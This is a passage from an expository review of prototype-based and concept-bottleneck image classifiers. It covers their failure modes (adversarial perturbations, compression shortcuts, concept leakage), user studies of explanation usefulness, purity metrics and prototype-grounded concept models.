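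In one experiment, researchers took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for a change to the pixels that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small a change for people to see. In one example, the network then matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received before, and still named the right species.

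In the other experiment, they saved the training images of 100 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left the rest unchanged. The trained network matched compressed test images to prototypes that looked right. The similarity scores dropped sharply for uncompressed versions of the same images, although the pictures looked almost the same to a person. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, but anyone looking at the prototype would have seen only part of a bird.

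The compression result matters more in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that noise designed to fool a network works on most networks, but many real data sets combine images from different cameras or hospitals, which may be compressed differently. In the earlier study by Nauta and colleagues, a viewer might at least have noticed that the prototype for webbed feet also had a distinctive colour, whereas a viewer can't see compression traces. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated both effects with example images, which shows that these failures can happen but not how often. They also found that more robust training reduces the problem but lowers accuracy somewhat, and they don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

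According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows that a prototype network can represent birds using only prototypes of cars.

This is possible because the classifier only needs reference points to measure distances from. Suppose training places the heads of woodpeckers near the code of one headlight and the feet of gulls near the code of one wheel. The classifier can then use distances to these car parts to tell the species apart as well as it could with distances to bird parts. The explanation would be accurate, since the network does compare the bird with a headlight, but a person would learn nothing about the bird from it.

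Ordinary ProtoPNet training can't produce this exact result, because its projection step takes each prototype from a photograph of the right species. But the network can still learn an equally arbitrary similarity between parts of birds. A prototype that shows a wing can match other wings for reasons that have nothing to do with how wings look to us.

### What people did with the explanations

These examples show what can go wrong, but only studies with people can show how much it matters. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 participants. Two were prototype methods: ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The other two highlight important regions of an image. There were two main tasks:

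- **Agreement:** participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct.
- **Distinction:** participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one. The names of the classes were hidden, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

Participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task they were right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer in only a fifth of cases. Kim and colleagues give these figures in a summary of all four methods, so the figures don't measure prototypes in particular.

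People's judgements of similarity differed from the similarities computed by ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The full explanations were also too complicated to test. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, and in pilot studies even a path of up to ten decisions overwhelmed people, so participants made only the last two. Participants still liked having explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

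*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked people to rate vague qualities on too fine a scale. It also objects that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without the network's similarity scores, which isn't how the network uses them. The objection about ratings is fair, but it doesn't affect the distinction task, where people only chose an answer. There was also a good reason to hide the scores, since participants could otherwise have picked the prediction with the highest total without looking at the prototypes.

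More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *EPIC* (2025), which explains existing image classifiers with prototypes, participants were justifiably confident in correct predictions but had trouble spotting wrong ones. They did better on another task, beating chance when they had to work out from two explanations which of two classes the model had chosen. *ProDG* (2026) reports a mildly positive result on a similar task, where one explanation came from the classes that the network responded to most strongly and the other from random classes.

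Pardyl and colleagues also had encouraging results when they tested DisParQ, their network of part prototypes, with 120 participants. People saw a prototype and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were right 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for an earlier prototype network called PIP-Net, and 53 per cent for a method that finds concepts using language. After the same correction for guessing, they knew the answer in about 59, 47 and 37 per cent of cases.

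Prototypes also helped people anticipate an agent's failures in a study by Vamshi and Yang, although they did not make people more confident overall. Two groups of 25 people watched the agent drive in a racing game. One group saw prototypical situations for the agent's actions, and the other saw no explanation.

So people seem better at using prototypes to predict what a model will do than at judging whether it is right. This makes sense because a wrong prediction is usually based on real similarities. If a network mistakes one gull species for another, the bird probably does resemble the prototypes of the wrong species, and a faithful explanation will show that resemblance. To see the mistake, a person would have to know which differences matter, and non-experts usually don't know this.

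Experts don't necessarily do better. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages: unaided, with a model's estimate, and with the estimate plus a prototype-based explanation.

| Stage | Average error (days) | Estimates that agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
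| Unaided | 23.5 | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 | 70% |
| With the estimate and prototypes | 14.3 | 73% |

The last improvement was not statistically significant, but a study with ten people could easily miss a modest benefit. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its answers. Prototypes made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates but didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it.

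Participants also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent after seeing the prototypes, and another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Some clinicians' estimates got worse. Those who said the explanations helped generally improved, but Nicolson and colleagues found nothing that could have predicted this beforehand. One possible reason for the disagreement is that some clinicians look for different features in an ultrasound image from those the prototypes showed.

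### Information that survives discretisation

A person may read a concept correctly and still not know all the information the model gets from it. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and co-workers drew attention to this problem, called leakage, in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "has stripes", and then predict the class from them.

A concept can easily leak other information when it is represented by a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a network gives eight kinds of blue toy object "blue" scores of 0.60, 0.65 and so on up to 0.95. All eight count as blue, but a classifier could determine each one's shape and size from its exact score.

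Discretisation removes this channel, because every blue object now has the same value, 1. But a set of discrete concepts can still have unused combinations. CLEVR has eight colours, which take 3 bits to tell apart. Eight yes-or-no concepts, one for each colour, have 256 possible combinations, or 8 bits. A network could mark large blue objects as "blue" and small ones as "blue" and "green". Training with concept labels penalises this, but the network might still do it for a few objects if it improved the final prediction enough.

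Groups learned without labels leave even more room for extra information, as the spare slots in the swapping network did. In the Neural Concept Binder, most blocks had up to 50 groups when trained on CLEVR. Fifty equally common groups can carry 5.6 bits, 2.6 more than colour requires. In one of the model's printed explanations, a single group contained both small objects and blue objects, so its index mixed size with colour. The model's accuracy figures don't show how common such mixing is, because the decision trees used all the blocks together.

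Merging groups can reduce leakage. If a user merged the groups in a colour block until each colour had only one, the spare capacity would disappear. But errors could still leak information. If the model put small red objects in the purple group more often than large red ones, the colour index would still contain some information about size. Testing for this would require training probes to predict the other factors from each block, as Ge and colleagues did for continuous codes.

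### Purity, and what to do about mixed prototypes

Chen and colleagues wrote that the image patches closest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally all show the same thing, and illustrated this with three prototypes. In 2023, Meike Nauta and co-workers introduced PIP-Net along with a purity score that measures this, using photographs in which people have marked the position of each body part. For each prototype, one collects the patches that match it best and finds the body part that appears most often. Purity is the share of those patches that show this part.

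Pardyl and colleagues measured purity on bird photographs with 15 marked points per bird. DisParQ scored 54.5 per cent. PIP-Net scored 37.3 per cent before training with class labels and 47.0 per cent afterwards. The language-based method scored 16.1 per cent, and the sparse autoencoders they tested scored at most 15.1 per cent. DisParQ, PIP-Net and the language-based method rank in the same order here as in the test with 120 people. This is some evidence that purity measures something people notice, although the comparison covers only three methods and the participants also saw cars and other objects.

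Purity measures which part a prototype matches, but not which property of that part it responds to. The prototype that showed webbed feet but responded mainly to hue could have high purity, because the red regions it matched could all be feet. A prototype can also have high purity while depending on JPEG compression. Purity therefore addresses only part of the objection that the network measures similarity differently from how people judge it.

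People can also judge consistency directly, without marked parts. For each prototype, *Tell me why* (2025) took 50 random images in which the prototype had influenced the prediction, and measured how many fell into the most common category. One prototype matched a bird's breast in every image, and another matched people in 82 per cent. A third responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature. The third shows how reading prototypes can help people find flaws in a classifier, since one that relies on signatures has probably found a shortcut.

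The obvious way to correct a prototype that mixes two concepts is to split it. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes how real users can do this. They first say whether a prototype is inconsistent. If it is, they label its patches A or B, and the method creates a separate prototype for each label. Finally, they judge whether the new prototypes are more consistent than the original. This procedure requires much less of people than the corrections simulated for the swapping network would have.

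Splitting can make a model's concepts clearer and its predictions more precise. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested this on a classifier that recognises classes by a few shared features instead of prototypes. They trained it on photographs of both birds and cars, so any feature responding to both was clearly mixed. Their method, which groups the network's internal activations automatically, separated birds from cars in every such feature. On the thousand classes of ImageNet, they had the model list enough candidate classes to include the right one 88 per cent of the time. These lists were a third shorter after splitting.

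### Tying a name to a picture

The most direct answer to these objections is to show people exactly which pictures define each named concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, do this by adding prototypes to a concept bottleneck model:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as a person's hair, lips and nose.
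2. The model compares each part with its prototypes and turns the similarities into probabilities.
3. Every prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, such as "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". The image part takes over the concepts of the prototypes it resembles.
4. The model rounds each concept to 0 or 1, to limit leakage, and predicts the class from the results.

A user can check whether each picture in the table of prototypes matches its list of concepts. In this model, "red" means only that some part of the image is similar, by the network's measure, to one of the prototypes marked as red.

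Two measures are meant to make the pictures represent the prototypes accurately. During training, the model decodes each prototype into an image, encodes that image again, and uses only the re-encoded version, so the prototype can't contain anything that isn't in its picture. Halfway through training, the model also replaces every prototype with the most similar part of a real training image.

These measures rule out hidden information in the prototype, but they don't solve the compression problem. The picture itself contains traces of JPEG compression that people can't see, and re-encoding would preserve them. "Looks like this picture" still refers to similarity as the network measures it.

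The added pictures cost little accuracy. The table compares the model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model, in per cent.

| Images | Concepts, ordinary | Concepts, with prototypes | Task, ordinary | Task, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Faces | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The bird result is weaker evidence than it seems, because for birds the model compares codes that another network computed from whole photographs, not parts or pixels. A user could look at the photograph behind a prototype, but it would show an entire bird, not which part made the network predict a red breast or a short beak.

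To test corrections, Colamonaco and colleagues relabelled 30 per cent of the 3s in the training data as 1s and 30 per cent of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then showed one digit and carried the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. This is an advantage over an ordinary concept bottleneck model, which has no labelled prototypes to correct.

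However, a picture of a 3 labelled "1" is about the easiest mistake to find. The paper reports no user study of whether people would notice subtler errors, such as a prototype for "young" that actually responds to make-up. People would also have many prototypes to check, since the model used 30 for the digits, 120 for faces and 350 for birds. Using more prototypes generally made it more accurate.

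The number of prototypes is high partly because each one stands for a combination of concepts, like the whole-input prototypes for the toy objects. In a test with CLEVR-style objects, a typical prototype was a small cyan metal sphere. Those objects come in 96 combinations, and the model did best with 100 prototypes. Separate codebooks for size, color, material and shape would need only 15 in total. The prototypes in this model only illustrate concepts that the labels have separated.

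When concepts share prototypes, correcting one concept in a single prediction can also change others, because the model can discard every prototype that disagrees with the correction. When true values were supplied in random order, discarding them this way improved the other predictions for birds, whose features strongly depend on one another. For faces, it worked less well than changing only the corrected concept.
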